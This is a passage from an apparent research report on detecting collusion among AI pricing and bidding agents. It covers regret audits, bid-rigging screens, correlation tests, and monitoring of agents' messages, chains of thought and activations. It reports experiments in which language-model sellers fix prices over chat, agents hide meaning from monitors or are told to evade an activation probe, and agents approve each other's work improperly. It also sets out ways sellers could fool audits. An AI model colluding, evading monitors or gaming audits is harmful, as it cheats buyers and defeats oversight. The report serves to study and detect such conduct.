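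To allow for the noise, the auditor adds a margin of error to the estimated regret. The seller passes if the total is no more than twice a target, r. Hartline and colleagues prove that the following number of rounds is enough:

T = 2 × ln(2k²/α) × (kP/r)² × (1/m + 1)².

Here k is the number of possible prices, P the highest price, m the smallest probability with which the seller posts any price, and α the accepted chance of a wrong verdict. With that much data, a seller whose regret is at most r passes with probability 1 − α, and one whose regret is at least 2r fails with the same probability.

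For the lookup agent, with r at 0.5 cents, m at 0.1 and α at 5%, T is about 2 million rounds if there are two prices. With ten prices up to 10 cents and m at 0.02, T is about 1.7 billion, more than twelve times the number of x402 payments that Ling and colleagues counted on Base in 280 days. Even a seller with an estimated regret of zero needs a quarter of these rounds before the margin of error is small enough for the seller to pass. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement is large and suggest the audit for markets with very frequent trades.

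More experiments would reduce the data needed, but they cost the seller money. A lookup agent that otherwise always chose the better price would lose about 0.15 cents a round by posting the worse one a tenth of the time. A language model that only writes down a price has no probabilities to report, but its operator could in principle add a small program that records the model's choice and replaces it with a random price in a known share of rounds.

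### Prices the seller never posts

The 2024 audit requires a seller to have some chance of posting every price in every round. Some honest sellers do not meet this requirement, for example because they charge 2.99 and never 3.00. The 2025 refinement by Hartline and colleagues uses a pessimistic estimate for prices the seller had no chance of posting. The auditor assumes that such a price would have sold as much as the nearest lower price the seller might have posted or, if there is none, that every buyer would have accepted it.

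This rule barely affects the seller at 2.99, because the same sales at 3.00 would have earned only a cent more each. But a lookup agent that always charges 8 cents fails the audit, even though its true regret is zero. The auditor assumes that the 70% of buyers who paid 8 would also have paid 10, which would have raised the profit from 5.6 cents to 7. The agent's pessimistic regret is therefore 1.4, above the pass mark of 1. Hartline and colleagues accept such failures because they think a seller should have to demonstrate that it competes. They prove that their method is at least as lenient as any audit that reliably fails sellers with lasting regret.

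They also show that an auditor can do without the recorded probabilities if the seller changes its pricing slowly. If the seller charged 10 cents in 100 of the last 1,000 rounds, the probability of that price was likely close to 0.1. But the auditor would need to know that the pricing had changed slowly, and how to test this is still an open question.

### Sellers that pass when they should fail

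The most serious weakness is that the auditor knows only a range of possible costs. The auditor uses the cost in that range that gives the lowest regret. A price of 8 cents is a cartel price for a translator whose true cost is 2 cents, but it would be the competitive price if both translators' costs were 5 cents. An auditor who allows costs that high will find no regret. If the auditor can rule out costs above 3 cents, the regret is still $20 a day.

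Hartline and colleagues found the same problem in simulations with Q-learning sellers that had no memory of past prices. In 100 runs of a million rounds each, the sellers mostly settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, against competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller learned with its true cost of 0.1. Its estimated regret was about 0.012 at that cost, but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail the audit if the auditor knew its cost and pass if the auditor considered 0.3 plausible.

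An auditor therefore needs independent evidence about costs. Pricing software could log the cost that its operator enters, as Hartline and colleagues suggest. For a translation agent, much of the cost is probably the language model fee, which providers often publish.

The method also assumes that a seller's cost stays the same, though small changes cause little error. If network fees raise both translators' costs from 2 cents to 3 halfway through the audit, they will raise their prices from 6 cents to about 6.7. An auditor who assumes a constant cost of 2.5 cents will find a regret of only $1.25 a day. The error grows with the square of the change in cost, so a large swing in fees could cause an honest seller to fail the audit.

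Shifts in demand don't bias the estimates, but a seller can pass the audit by not responding to those shifts. The lookup agent could earn 6.3 cents a round by matching its price to the type of buyer. If it always charges 8, it earns 5.6 cents and has no calibrated regret, because its prices don't reveal that it can tell the buyers apart. Two sellers could exploit this by both holding their prices when they know demand has fallen. Hartline and colleagues accept this gap because an auditor cannot know what a seller privately believes.

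A pass applies only to one run of the program. Hartline and colleagues imagine a seller that flips a coin to decide whether to run a collusive program or a competitive one. If the coin selects the competitive program, the seller passes, even if the auditor knows about the coin. They prove that observable data cannot support a verdict on the program as a whole. Regular audits would help, but an operator in an open marketplace could abandon an account before its transcript was long enough to test, then register another.

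### Honest sellers that fail

A seller that learns badly can have high regret without colluding. Hartline and colleagues don't consider this a serious objection, since firms use pricing software to make money and good algorithms are readily available. But a cheap agent left on its default settings could still fail the audit. The GPT agents in Lee's experiment, which charged more than a monopolist and earned less than competitors, would probably fail too, though in their case the audit would at least have found prices that hurt buyers.

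Failing a seller that charges too little is harder to defend. If one translator charges 4 cents while its rival charges 6, it earns $240 a day when it could have earned $320. Its regret of $80 is larger than that of a cartel member charging 8 cents. An auditor should check whether the more profitable price was higher or lower than the seller's actual price before treating a failed audit as evidence of overcharging.

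### Shared signals and bans on communication

*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) challenges the idea that regret can reveal coordination at all. It describes an auction in which bidders shift their bids according to a shared random signal. Their calibrated regret was positive, but no higher than when each bidder kept the same distribution of bids without coordinating. The regret came from how widely the bids were scattered, so an auditor could not detect the shared signal from one bidder's transcript and would have to compare bidders. The scheme is fragile, however, because bidders that each maximised their own profit would stop using the signal.

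According to the same work, an auditor who uses the same rounds to pick the best replacement prices and to measure their gain will overestimate regret, and the error grows with the number of price levels. The auditor can avoid this by choosing the replacements on one half of the data and measuring the gain on the other.

Some lawmakers would like to stop algorithms from exchanging information, even implicitly through their prices. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, argue that a blanket ban would also prohibit competitive learning. They consider a learner with three actions, which earn 0.5, −1 and 0 in one state of the market and −1, 1 and 0 in another. Suppose the market spends 100 rounds in the first state, then 100 in the second.

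A learner with no calibrated regret must use the first action throughout the first state, because that state might continue, and earns 50. In the second state it can use the first action for at most 50 more rounds, because after that, replacing it with the third action would have earned more. It must use the second action for the remaining rounds, of which there are at least 50. Its total is at least 50 − 50 + 50 = 50, while no single action would have earned more than 0. Its choices therefore contain valuable information about the market, although nobody sent a message.

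Hartline and colleagues extend this result to games between two learning algorithms, but they concede that their worst-case construction may not represent typical markets. The result is a good reason not to ban every implicit signal, but it doesn't justify letting competitors pool confidential data through a shared supplier. The three researchers themselves call for closer scrutiny of such arrangements.

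### What a public ledger can supply

A blockchain holds only part of the transcript that these audits need. It records completed payments, so an auditor can check that every sale in a seller's log has a matching payment. But it doesn't record buyers who received an x402 price quote and left without paying. Without a record of these refusals, an auditor cannot tell whether a seller who made ten sales at 8 cents quoted that price to 12 potential buyers or 100.

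The seller would have to provide the missing quotes and its price probabilities. Hartline and colleagues note that the seller could use cryptography to prove that it drew its prices from the probabilities it reported. For example, it could publish a sealed record of its probabilities on the blockchain before each round, then select the price using a public random number that nobody could have predicted.

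Most sellers also trade too little for this audit. By Jin and colleagues' figures, each selling address received an average of about 138 payments in 30 days. If each payment counted as a round, an average seller would need about 290 years to reach the minimum of roughly 490,000 rounds that the two-price audit requires. Only the busiest sellers could produce enough data, and their data may not be genuine. A translator that wanted to justify a price of 8 cents could buy its own translations at that price to make demand there look stronger than it is. The money would return to its operator, so the deception would cost little more than the network fees.

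## Comparing bidders with one another

Comparing sellers can still help detect collusion when no single seller has enough data for an audit. Competition authorities have long done this to find bid rigging, in which firms that should be competing for a contract agree on who will win it. The other firms usually submit cover bids, which are meant to lose while making the auction look competitive.

### The spread of bids

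Suppose a buyer's agent invites five translators to bid on a batch of documents, and the lowest bid wins. The table compares a set of competitive bids with a set of rigged ones.

| | Bids in cents | Coefficient of variation | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing | 60, 64, 70, 78, 88 | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| Rigged | 80, 85, 86, 87, 88 | 0.04 | 3.9 |

The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the bids divided by their mean. It tends to fall in a cartel, because cover bids no longer depend only on each firm's own costs. Relative distance is the gap between the two lowest bids divided by the standard deviation of the losing bids. It tends to rise in a cartel, because the cartel keeps its cover bids close together and safely above the chosen winner's bid. The gap alone can be misleading, since here it is 6.7% of the lowest bid in the competing set and 6.3% in the rigged one.

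*On suspicious tracks* (2023), a study of railway contracts, cites evidence from Japan, Canada and Switzerland that the gap between a cartel's winning bid and the other bids tends to be large. In the Swiss canton of Ticino, every road builder belonged to a cartel that rigged every contract from 1999 to 2005. Imhof (2017), in *Econometric Tests to Detect Bid-rigging Cartels*, found that the two statistics together flagged 82% of the cartel's contracts.

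Choosing a threshold that works in every market is difficult. *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks* (Imhof, Viklund and Huber, 2025) gives figures for several markets. In one Swiss market, the median coefficient of variation was 0.046 under the cartel and 0.065 without it. Flagging every auction below 0.047 would catch about half the rigged auctions there, along with a quarter of the competitive ones. In Brazil, the medians were 0.061 with a cartel and 0.161 without, so a typical rigged auction there had about the same coefficient of variation as a typical competitive auction in the Swiss market.

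These statistics also require the losing bids, which a blockchain payment record doesn't contain. A buyer's agent that asks several sellers for quotes would have them, so buyers are better placed than outside observers to run this kind of screen.

### Correlation that costs don't explain

Another approach compares pairs of firms over many auctions. Two honest firms' bids will rise and fall together if some contracts cost more to carry out than others. *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion* (Bajari and Ye, 2003) therefore predicts each bid from public information, such as an engineer's cost estimate, the firm's distance from the site and its spare capacity. The residual is the part of the bid that this information doesn't explain. If firms compete and their remaining cost differences are private and independent, their residuals should be uncorrelated.

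For a correlation r over n shared auctions, the test statistic is

½ × ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)] × √(n − 3).

Uncorrelated firms score outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time. In Bajari and Ye's data on road maintenance in Minnesota and the Dakotas, two firms that met in 67 auctions had a correlation of −0.52 and a score of −4.7. A negative correlation can be suspicious too, because a firm submitting a cover bid has to bid high when its partner bids low.

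Four of the 23 pairs failed the test, compared with about one expected by chance. Three of those four pairs rarely bid against each other. Bajari and Ye then asked industry experts what markups were realistic, and concluded that competition explained the bids far better than collusion did. They also note that the test can easily go wrong. Many more pairs failed in an early version that left out each firm's experience in the state where the work was located.

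The test can also miss an obvious cartel. Imhof applied it to the Ticino cartel, where every pair of bidders should have failed, but only 15 of 133 pairs did (11%). The failure rate was slightly higher after the cartel ended, at 7 of 47 pairs (15%).

For example, two firms both bid in 62 auctions, and the correlation between their residuals was only −0.06 because two opposite patterns cancelled out. In the 50 auctions that a third firm won, both submitted cover bids, and the correlation was +0.35. In the 12 auctions that one of the pair won, it was −0.89.

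When Imhof kept only the auctions that one member of a pair had won, 24 of 35 pairs failed the test. This is weaker evidence of collusion than it seems, because the selection itself creates some negative correlation. The winner's bid is low by definition, whether or not the firms are colluding. Imhof also ran this version only on data from the cartel period, without a competitive period for comparison.

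### Learning from linked auctions

Later researchers trained software on proven cartels to combine many such statistics. Imhof and Wallimann (2021), in *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats*, examined bidders in groups of three because these can reveal larger cartels, while groups of four would miss a cartel of three. Imhof and colleagues reported that the method was 87–90% accurate on Swiss data and 92–95% accurate on data from Okinawa in Japan, but nobody had tested it on a country it wasn't trained on.

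Imhof and colleagues' own study addresses that question with data from 13 markets, mostly for construction work, in seven countries. They used a graph neural network, which learns from items and the links between them. Each item is an auction, described by statistics such as the coefficient of variation, and links join auctions with mostly the same bidders.

The strength of a link depends on the number of firms that bid in both auctions divided by the number that bid in either. If two auctions with four bidders each have three in common, the overlap is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. Links weaken as the time between auctions grows. The network combines each auction's statistics with those of its neighbours, repeats this once and then labels the auction as rigged or competitive. It can therefore use the neighbours to recognise a rigged auction even when that auction has an unusually wide spread of bids. The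 network labels auctions rather than firms, so investigators would have to work out which bidders were responsible.

The researchers tested the network on each market after training it on the others. Across eight Swiss and Okinawan markets, it was right 91.4% of the time on average, compared with 76.3% for a method that used the same statistics without the links. With Brazil, Finland and Sweden added, accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 74.3%. The researchers tried many combinations of training settings, and these are the results from the ones that were most accurate on the test markets. With other settings, accuracy on the original eight was as low as 79%, so accuracy in a new market would probably be lower than these results.

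In the 11-market test, the network caught 85% of rigged auctions and wrongly flagged 16% of honest ones, but these rates varied widely between markets. The table also includes two markets that the researchers held back for a final test, after training the network on all eleven.

| Market | Honest auctions flagged | Rigged auctions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss market A | 3 of 302 (1%) | 398 of 490 (81%) |
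| Swiss market D | 23 of 38 (61%) | 167 of 172 (97%) |
| Okinawa, smallest contracts | 53 of 143 (37%) | 209 of 220 (95%) |
| Finland | 98 of 310 (32%) | 132 of 161 (82%) |
| Brazil | 15 of 68 (22%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| Ohio school milk | 186 of 692 (27%) | 44 of 200 (22%) |
| California roads | 78 of 1,245 (6%) | No known cartel |

Some of the apparent errors in Okinawa may not be errors, because earlier research found signs that bid rigging continued there after the cartel officially ended. In Swiss market D, the same few firms bid against each other throughout, so the links between rigged and honest auctions probably made the honest ones look suspicious too. A marketplace in which the same agents meet thousands of times could have this problem as well.

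In Ohio, the network flagged honest auctions more often than rigged ones. Most of these auctions had only three bids, and cartel members may often have stayed out instead of submitting cover bids. Milk is also a standard product, unlike a road. A market for data lookups or short translations probably resembles school milk more than road building, so a network trained on construction cartels is unlikely to work well there. Training one on AI agents' auctions would require examples of proven cartels among the agents, which for now would probably have to come from experiments.

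### Agents that share a model

Bajari and Ye warned that two honest firms could look like a cartel if both based their bids on a quote from the same subcontractor. Honest agents that share a language model could also look like a cartel, because they may submit similar bids and make the same mistakes when given the same facts about a job.

*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) found that language models tend to act alike by default. They could adjust when a game rewarded acting differently, but they were worse than people at staying different. The similarity may not last in a real market. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes a freight market in which agents' choices were extremely similar on the first day. Whether they stayed similar depended on the market's institutions, since prices, capacity and ratings responded to what the agents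 did.

Similar bids can cost a seller money even if nobody bids less on average. Suppose two buyers bid for an item, the higher bidder wins and pays their bid, and each bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the bids are independent, the chance that both are below x is x², so the expected highest bid is the area under the curve 1 − x² from 0 to 1, which is 2/3. If the two bids are always identical, the expected highest bid is only 1/2, and the seller loses a quarter of its revenue. A test that uses only one bidder's record cannot detect this loss, because each bidder's bids have the same distribution in both cases.

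*Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues) measures how similar agents' bids are. The researchers created 60 agents by giving each of 20 language models, from 19 developers, three different sets of instructions. The agents bid on the same simulated orders for 200 rounds. The researchers then removed from each bid the part that an auditor could predict from the order's size, urgency and other features.

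Residual correlation averaged 0.053 (95% confidence interval 0.030 to 0.078) between two agents built on the same model, and 0.0001 between agents built on different models. The effect varied by developer, with averages from −0.05 to 0.17. Most of the models were small or old, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so the agents that operators use today may behave differently.

A correlation of 0.053 does little harm by itself. If residuals follow a bell curve, the amount that a second bidder adds to the expected price is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation. At 0.053, the seller loses less than 3% of that amount. The correlation would also be hard to detect, because even if all honest pairs were uncorrelated, an auditor would need about 1,400 shared auctions for an even chance of finding it in one pair.

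The correlation fell as sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, rose. The average was 0.070 at a temperature of zero, 0.053 at 0.3, 0.009 at 0.6 and slightly below zero at 1.0 and above. Only the figure for 0.3 is clearly different from zero on its own, but the downward trend is unlikely to be due to chance.

Xu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a higher temperature. This would disadvantage operators, because the agents' bids were about 80% more scattered at the highest temperature than at the lowest. An open marketplace also could not easily check which temperature an agent was using.

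### Why more data doesn't help

Xu and colleagues studied Ethereum to see how similar bidders are in a real market. The participants who add blocks of transactions to its ledger can auction the right to assemble each block, and specialists called block builders bid for it. The data cover 24 days and contain 77,684 bids from 39 bidders, each with a lasting public identity.

To wrongly flag only 5% of honest pairs, a screen has to set its threshold at the correlation that 5% of them exceed. Among pairs that had met in at least 1,000 auctions, 5% had correlations above 0.909. If honest bidders were independent, the threshold would be close to zero in a large dataset.

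Much of this similarity came from operators that ran several bidding accounts, which is lawful and common in this market. Leaving out pairs known to share an operator lowered the threshold to 0.81, and then leaving out pairs that submitted bids at nearly the same moments lowered it to 0.50. The second step assumes that such pairs share infrastructure, so 0.50 is too low if some of them are real competitors. Nobody has ruled out collusion among the remaining pairs, which would make 0.50 too high.

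More data would not solve the problem, because it reduces the random error in each pair's measured correlation but leaves similar bidders just as similar. Xu and colleagues showed this with 55 pairs that had met at least 3,000 times. As the number of auctions rose from 100 to 3,000, the 5% threshold fell from 0.153 to 0.028 in data shuffled to remove any real relationship, but only from 0.910 to 0.893 in the real data. Subtracting movements that many bidders shared didn't help much either.

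A screen with a threshold this high will miss conduct that matters. Under the bell-curve formula, the seller loses 29% of what the second bidder adds when the two bidders have a correlation of 0.50, and 56% when the correlation is 0.81. Xu and colleagues estimate that five bidders with a correlation of 0.50 could reduce sellers' revenue by 4.6% in the Ethereum auctions.

Auditors of other markets should not copy these thresholds, because block builders don't use language models to bid and have unusually similar information. An auditor of translation agents would have to measure how similar honest agents are, which requires knowing which agents are honest and who owns them.

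### Most accusations can be false

Even a screen with a low error rate can produce mostly false accusations when the conduct it looks for is rare. Xu and colleagues tested a screen that flags two accounts as having the same operator if their residual correlation is at least 0.80. In one day of Ethereum data, it caught 23 of 24 pairs known to share an operator and wrongly flagged 5.4% of the others.

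Suppose a marketplace with 100 accounts uses this screen to look for operators posing as their own competitors. Of the 4,950 possible pairs of accounts (100 × 99 ÷ 2), ten secretly share an operator. The screen will catch nearly all ten, but it will also flag 5.4% of the 4,940 innocent pairs, or about 267, so only about one flag in 29 will be correct. If the false flags are spread evenly, almost every account will be in at least one flagged pair. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.2%.

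A second test can increase the share of accusations that are correct. Suppose the auditor also checks whether the flagged accounts receive money from the same source, and this test catches 80% of guilty pairs and wrongly flags 5% of innocent ones. Both tests will flag about 8 guilty pairs and 13 innocent ones, so more than a third of the remaining accusations are correct. But this calculation holds only if the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If one company supplies both the wallets and the bidding software to many independent customers, both tests could flag the same innocent pairs.

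The screen also cannot distinguish a conspiracy from common ownership. Five of the most similar pairs in the Ethereum data had correlations of up to 0.992 and rarely outbid each other, as cartel members might, but each pair belonged to a single operator. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend counting independent operators instead of trying to identify conspiracies from correlated bids.

Another option is to use "safe tests", which competitive bidders always pass if certain assumptions about competition hold. *Missing Bids* (2023), a study of Japanese public works auctions, develops such tests and proves that they cannot help cartels, because they can only narrow the range of rewards and punishments available to hold a cartel together. However, some cartels will also pass.

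## Monitoring agents' messages, reasoning and internal activity

Investigators can rarely tell from bids and prices why two sellers charge the same amount. If the sellers are language models, investigators may also have the messages the models send each other, the reasoning they write before choosing a price, and records of their internal activity as they write. A message can prove that two agents made an agreement. Written reasoning can show what an agent was trying to achieve, if the agent's account is accurate, and internal activity might reveal a goal that the agent never writes down. None of this evidence shows whether rivals would punish a price cut. How much intent matters in law is a separate question.

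### Sellers that can talk

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on how sellers use a message channel. Five buyers and five sellers, all running GPT-4.1, traded metal in lots for 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer. In every round, the market matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices, and each matched pair traded at the midpoint of their two prices. In ten sessions, each seller could send one message a round to all the other sellers, although the instructions didn't suggest using it to collude. In another ten, sellers couldn't send messages.

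A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored each seller's private reasoning for signs of coordination, without seeing the messages. The scores were higher when sellers could exchange messages. Their asking prices also became more similar and stayed above $90, which the researchers treat as the competitive price. Without messages, sellers stopped asking for more than $90 after the first ten rounds.

It is less clear that sellers profited from exchanging messages. The average trade price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, while sellers' combined profit was lower with messages, at $451 against $613, but the confidence intervals overlap in both comparisons. Dividing profit by the margin per lot suggests that sellers sold about 43 lots a session with messages and 80 without, out of a possible 150, so they may have lost trades by asking too much. The $90 benchmark is also only a convention,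 because with five identical buyers and five identical sellers, supply equals demand at any price between $80 and $100. A price of $92 therefore isn't evidence of collusion by itself.

Monitoring the messages lowered prices, but not when sellers were under pressure over their margins. In another set of sessions, Agrawal and colleagues warned sellers that an overseer was reading their messages and that they would lose their licence if they colluded. If the overseer, also a language model, gave the messages its highest collusion score, it cut the sellers' messages to five characters for the rest of the session. The average trade price fell to $86.24. But when the instructions also included a message from the chief executive threatening to decommission sellers with poor margins, the average was $96.16, compared with $96.26 with the threat and no overseer.

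Mazur's *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* gives more direct evidence of agreements. Three buyers and three sellers traded through sealed bids over eight rounds. Their instructions were to maximise their total profit, and they could also use a chat channel. Sellers often proposed minimum prices or took turns winning. In one game, an agent running Grok 4 announced that it would ask for 90 and told the other two sellers to ask for at least 91.

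The language model o3 read the logs and scored each agent's conduct for illegality out of 10. Across 13 models, the share of games that scored 7 or more ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. The scores rest on the judgement of o3 alone, which was also one of the 13 models scored. They measure what the agents said, not whether buyers paid more.

Mazur then let sellers message buyers but not one another, and reports examples from these games but no rates. In one example, a seller and a buyer repeatedly agreed to ask for 40 and bid 64, so they traded at 52. The scoring model rated this 9 out of 10 for illegality. That score is questionable because, although the deal may have shut out other sellers, a buyer and a seller who agree on a price are usually just trading.

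Agents can also hide meaning in ordinary text, so an innocent-looking log doesn't rule out an agreement. Fish and colleagues' experiments showed that sellers can sometimes keep prices high without one.

### Honest reasoning about high prices

Many language models write out their reasoning in a "chain of thought" before they answer. An auditor could read this text for signs of collusion, but it may not describe what drove the price. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) checked how accurate the chains of thought were for nine models. They used the same kind of market as Fish and colleagues, with two or three sellers running the same model for 300 rounds.

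They separated two ways the reasoning could be accurate. An agent reports its causes accurately if the things it claims to respond to predict its prices. In tests with two sellers, another language model listed the causal claims in each round's reasoning, such as "my rival's price affects mine". The researchers then tested statistically whether past values of one quantity, such as the rival's price, helped predict another. They scored the agent from 0 to 1 on how well the links it claimed matched those found by the tests.

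An agent reports its intent accurately if it competes or cooperates as it claims to. Lee and Park used keywords to label each round's reasoning as competitive, cooperative or neutral. They labelled a price competitive if it was lower than the rival's last price, cooperative if it was higher, and neutral if it was about the same. They compared how often each label appeared in the reasoning and in the prices.

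The table shows results for six of the nine models. A negative profit index means sellers earned less than they would have under competition.

| Model | Profit index, two sellers | Profit index, three sellers | Accuracy about causes, two sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
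| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | −0.55 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 | 0.67 |

The models' accuracy about causes did not predict collusion. The models with the highest and lowest profits had almost the same accuracy, and GPT-5, the most accurate, earned well above the competitive profit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less accurate than most about causes, but it had the smallest gap between stated and actual intent, and it was generally cooperating when it claimed to be.

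An agent's written reasoning can easily be accurate even when its prices are high. Suppose a translation agent writes that it will keep its price at 8 cents because its rival would match any cut, and then does so. It has correctly described both the reason for its decision and what it intended to do, so an auditor who looks for mismatches between its words and its conduct will find none.

However, that auditor could still read the sentence. Lee and Park reasonably conclude that monitoring the chain of thought cannot be the only safeguard, but their paper's title goes further and claims that it cannot detect collusion. They never tested a monitor that checks the reasoning for collusive plans, and they acknowledge that a regulator could recognise coordination from the Claude models' reasoning alone. Their evidence shows that an agent whose reasoning is consistent may still be colluding.

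Their measures are also rough. Two sellers that have settled at the monopoly price charge the same amount, so the intent test labels their prices neutral. The test also compares totals instead of individual rounds, so an agent could cooperate in 100 rounds, claim to cooperate in a different 100, and appear completely honest. In markets with three sellers, the researchers checked which rivals each agent mentioned and which rivals' prices predicted its own. In one GPT-5 run, all six possible links appeared in both the reasoning and the prices. The paper's formula should give this run a score of 1, but the paper reports 0.68, so its exact figures for three sellers should be treated with caution.

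Collusive language can also lead auditors to overestimate collusion. In Lee's experiment, the Gemini agents that stayed at 3.00 were probably just making a mistake, but an auditor who relied on their notes would have concluded that they had formed a successful cartel.

### How an activation probe works

As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that turns such a list into a score. To train one, researchers record activations from agents that are colluding and from agents that are not. They then use logistic regression to give each number in the list a weight, so that the weighted sum tends to be high for colluding agents and low for the others.

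A real list contains thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.8, an agent with activations of 1 and 2 scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. An agent with activations of 0.5 and −1 scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.5.

Rose, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, used probes to look for collusion in groups of four agents, where either two or none were colluding. One of their methods takes the highest probe score in the group. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. If the agents score 2.2, 1.8, 0.1 and −0.5, the second method gives 2.0 − (−0.2) = 2.2.

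Their benchmark, NARCBench, has 50 scenarios in which a committee of agents votes between two options. The researchers ran each scenario once with honest members and once with two members secretly told to steer the vote. They measured detection performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen collusive run scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

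All five methods scored 1.00 on committee topics that the probe had not seen in training. The best method averaged 0.84 and the worst 0.54 on six other kinds of task, including code reviews and a scheme to inflate a share price. In a blackjack game where two agents signalled to each other through table talk, the five methods scored between 0.90 and 1.00, while a language model that read the conversation could not tell colluding players from honest ones.

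A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most collusion when false alarms must be rare. In a later version of the work, Rose and colleagues set the threshold so that no more than 1% of honest runs would trigger a false alarm. Their best method caught only 38% of collusive runs on the six other tasks. This figure is imprecise because those tasks included only 36 honest runs, so a single false alarm would push the rate above 1%.

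### Told to collude, or choosing to

Every colluder in NARCBench had instructions to collude, and no honest agent did. A probe could therefore score perfectly by detecting the instruction, without detecting anything about what the agent chose to do. Rose and colleagues recognised that differences between the prompts might explain part of their results, and suggested also testing agents that knew about the scheme but did not take part.

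Mohsin and Rahman (2026) ran a test of this kind in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* They reused the committee scenarios with groups of three to eight agents, and compared 1,000 attempts at collusion with 1,900 runs without any. In some of the 1,900 runs, agents received the same secret instruction and private invitation as the colluders, plus a sentence telling them that they had decided not to go along, and then refused in the private channel.

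A probe trained by the NARCBench method could not distinguish colluders from these refusers. A second published technique, which Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt because its code was not available, flagged 88% of colluders, 85% of refusers and 76% of agents that had used a private channel for honest coordination.

The researchers next trained a probe that treated refusers as honest. It separated colluders from refusers perfectly, but it could have done so by detecting the extra sentence in the refusers' instructions. To check, they removed the secret instruction and the private messages from the model's input, leaving the agents' own public replies, and scored those replies again. The AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. It fell only to between 0.75 and 0.80 in a code-review task and with two other models, so the instruction may not explain all of the separation. The altered text was also unlike anything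 in the probe's training data, which could explain part of the drop.

Another group of agents all received the same instruction and were told that joining was their own decision. A probe trained to distinguish those that joined from those that refused therefore cannot rely on the instruction. The table compares this probe with the other two.

| Test | NARCBench method | Trained with refusers | Trained on free choices |
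|---|---|---|---|
| Colluders against refusers (AUROC) | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same, with the instruction removed (AUROC) | Not reported | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Attempts caught with 1% false alarms | 6% | 86% | 45% |

The activations therefore contain some information about the agent's choice, but not enough for a reliable alarm. The 45% figure comes from the best of several versions, and Mohsin and Rahman found that more examples of agents joining did not improve detection. If ten of a marketplace's 1,000 groups of sellers colluded, this probe would catch four or five of them and wrongly flag about ten honest groups. Its worst false alarms came from agents that had agreed privately on something harmless, as two translators sharing a long contract might do.

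The probe trained with refusers catches more, but it also flagged 59% of runs in which agents received the instruction and never acted on it. In a market, a seller could make an honest rival look guilty by sending it an unwanted invitation to join a cartel, if such an invitation affects activations the way the instruction does, which nobody has tested.

### Goals without an instruction

An operator could also train an agent to collude, which would leave no instruction to detect. Mohsin and Rahman trained one copy of their model on replies from colluders, with the secret instruction removed, and another copy on replies from agents that had coordinated honestly. They then gave all the agents the same honest instructions. In a pilot, agents running the first copy voted for the colluders' option 96% of the time, while agents running the second copy or the original model never did.

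The probe trained with refusers separated the two trained copies almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.995, and the probe trained on free choices scored 0.93. Both still performed well on messages written before any colluder had argued publicly for the chosen option. The probes may therefore respond to a collusive goal even when no instruction mentions one, or they may have detected some trace of the training in the colluders' writing style. The test covered only ten scenarios.

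Their alarm thresholds worked less well. The probe trained with refusers flagged every run with the collusive copy, but also 21% of runs with the honestly trained copy and 28% with the original model. The probe trained on free choices raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the collusive runs. An auditor would have to reset the threshold using known-honest agents from the market in question.

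The most important case for pricing agents is collusion that nobody requested or trained for, as in Fish and colleagues' experiments, and this is where the evidence for probes is weakest. Mohsin and Rahman tested their probe on published records of agents that improperly approved one another's work, and it did no better than guessing. A simple classifier that counted words scored 0.89 because the agents openly discussed what they were doing.

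Rose and colleagues ran a similar experiment, in which a software fault kept agents from sending enough information for a proper check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved work anyway. Three of the five probe methods did no better than guessing, and the best scored 0.73. A language model that read the agents' explanations found talk of collusion in only two of the 229 rounds. The researchers note that the agents may have shown poor judgement rather than colluded, in which case there was no hidden plan for either kind of monitor to find.

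Colluders may also try to avoid detection. When Mohsin and Rahman told agents that a monitor was watching their internal states and told colluders to evade it, the share of attempts caught fell from 87% to 55%. Resetting the monitor's threshold recovered much of the loss. Agents trained specifically to defeat the monitor would probably be harder to catch, but Mohsin and Rahman did not test any.

### Agents that belong to strangers

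In all these experiments, the researchers controlled every agent and could record whatever they wanted. In a decentralised marketplace, operators, model companies and the agents' trading partners each have only part of that access.

Agents exchange A2A messages directly, so the sender and recipient have copies but the blockchain and the payment facilitator do not. A translation agent that received a proposal to fix prices could give it to an auditor, but members of a working cartel have little reason to come forward. The auditor would also need proof that the message was real, such as the sender's cryptographic signature.

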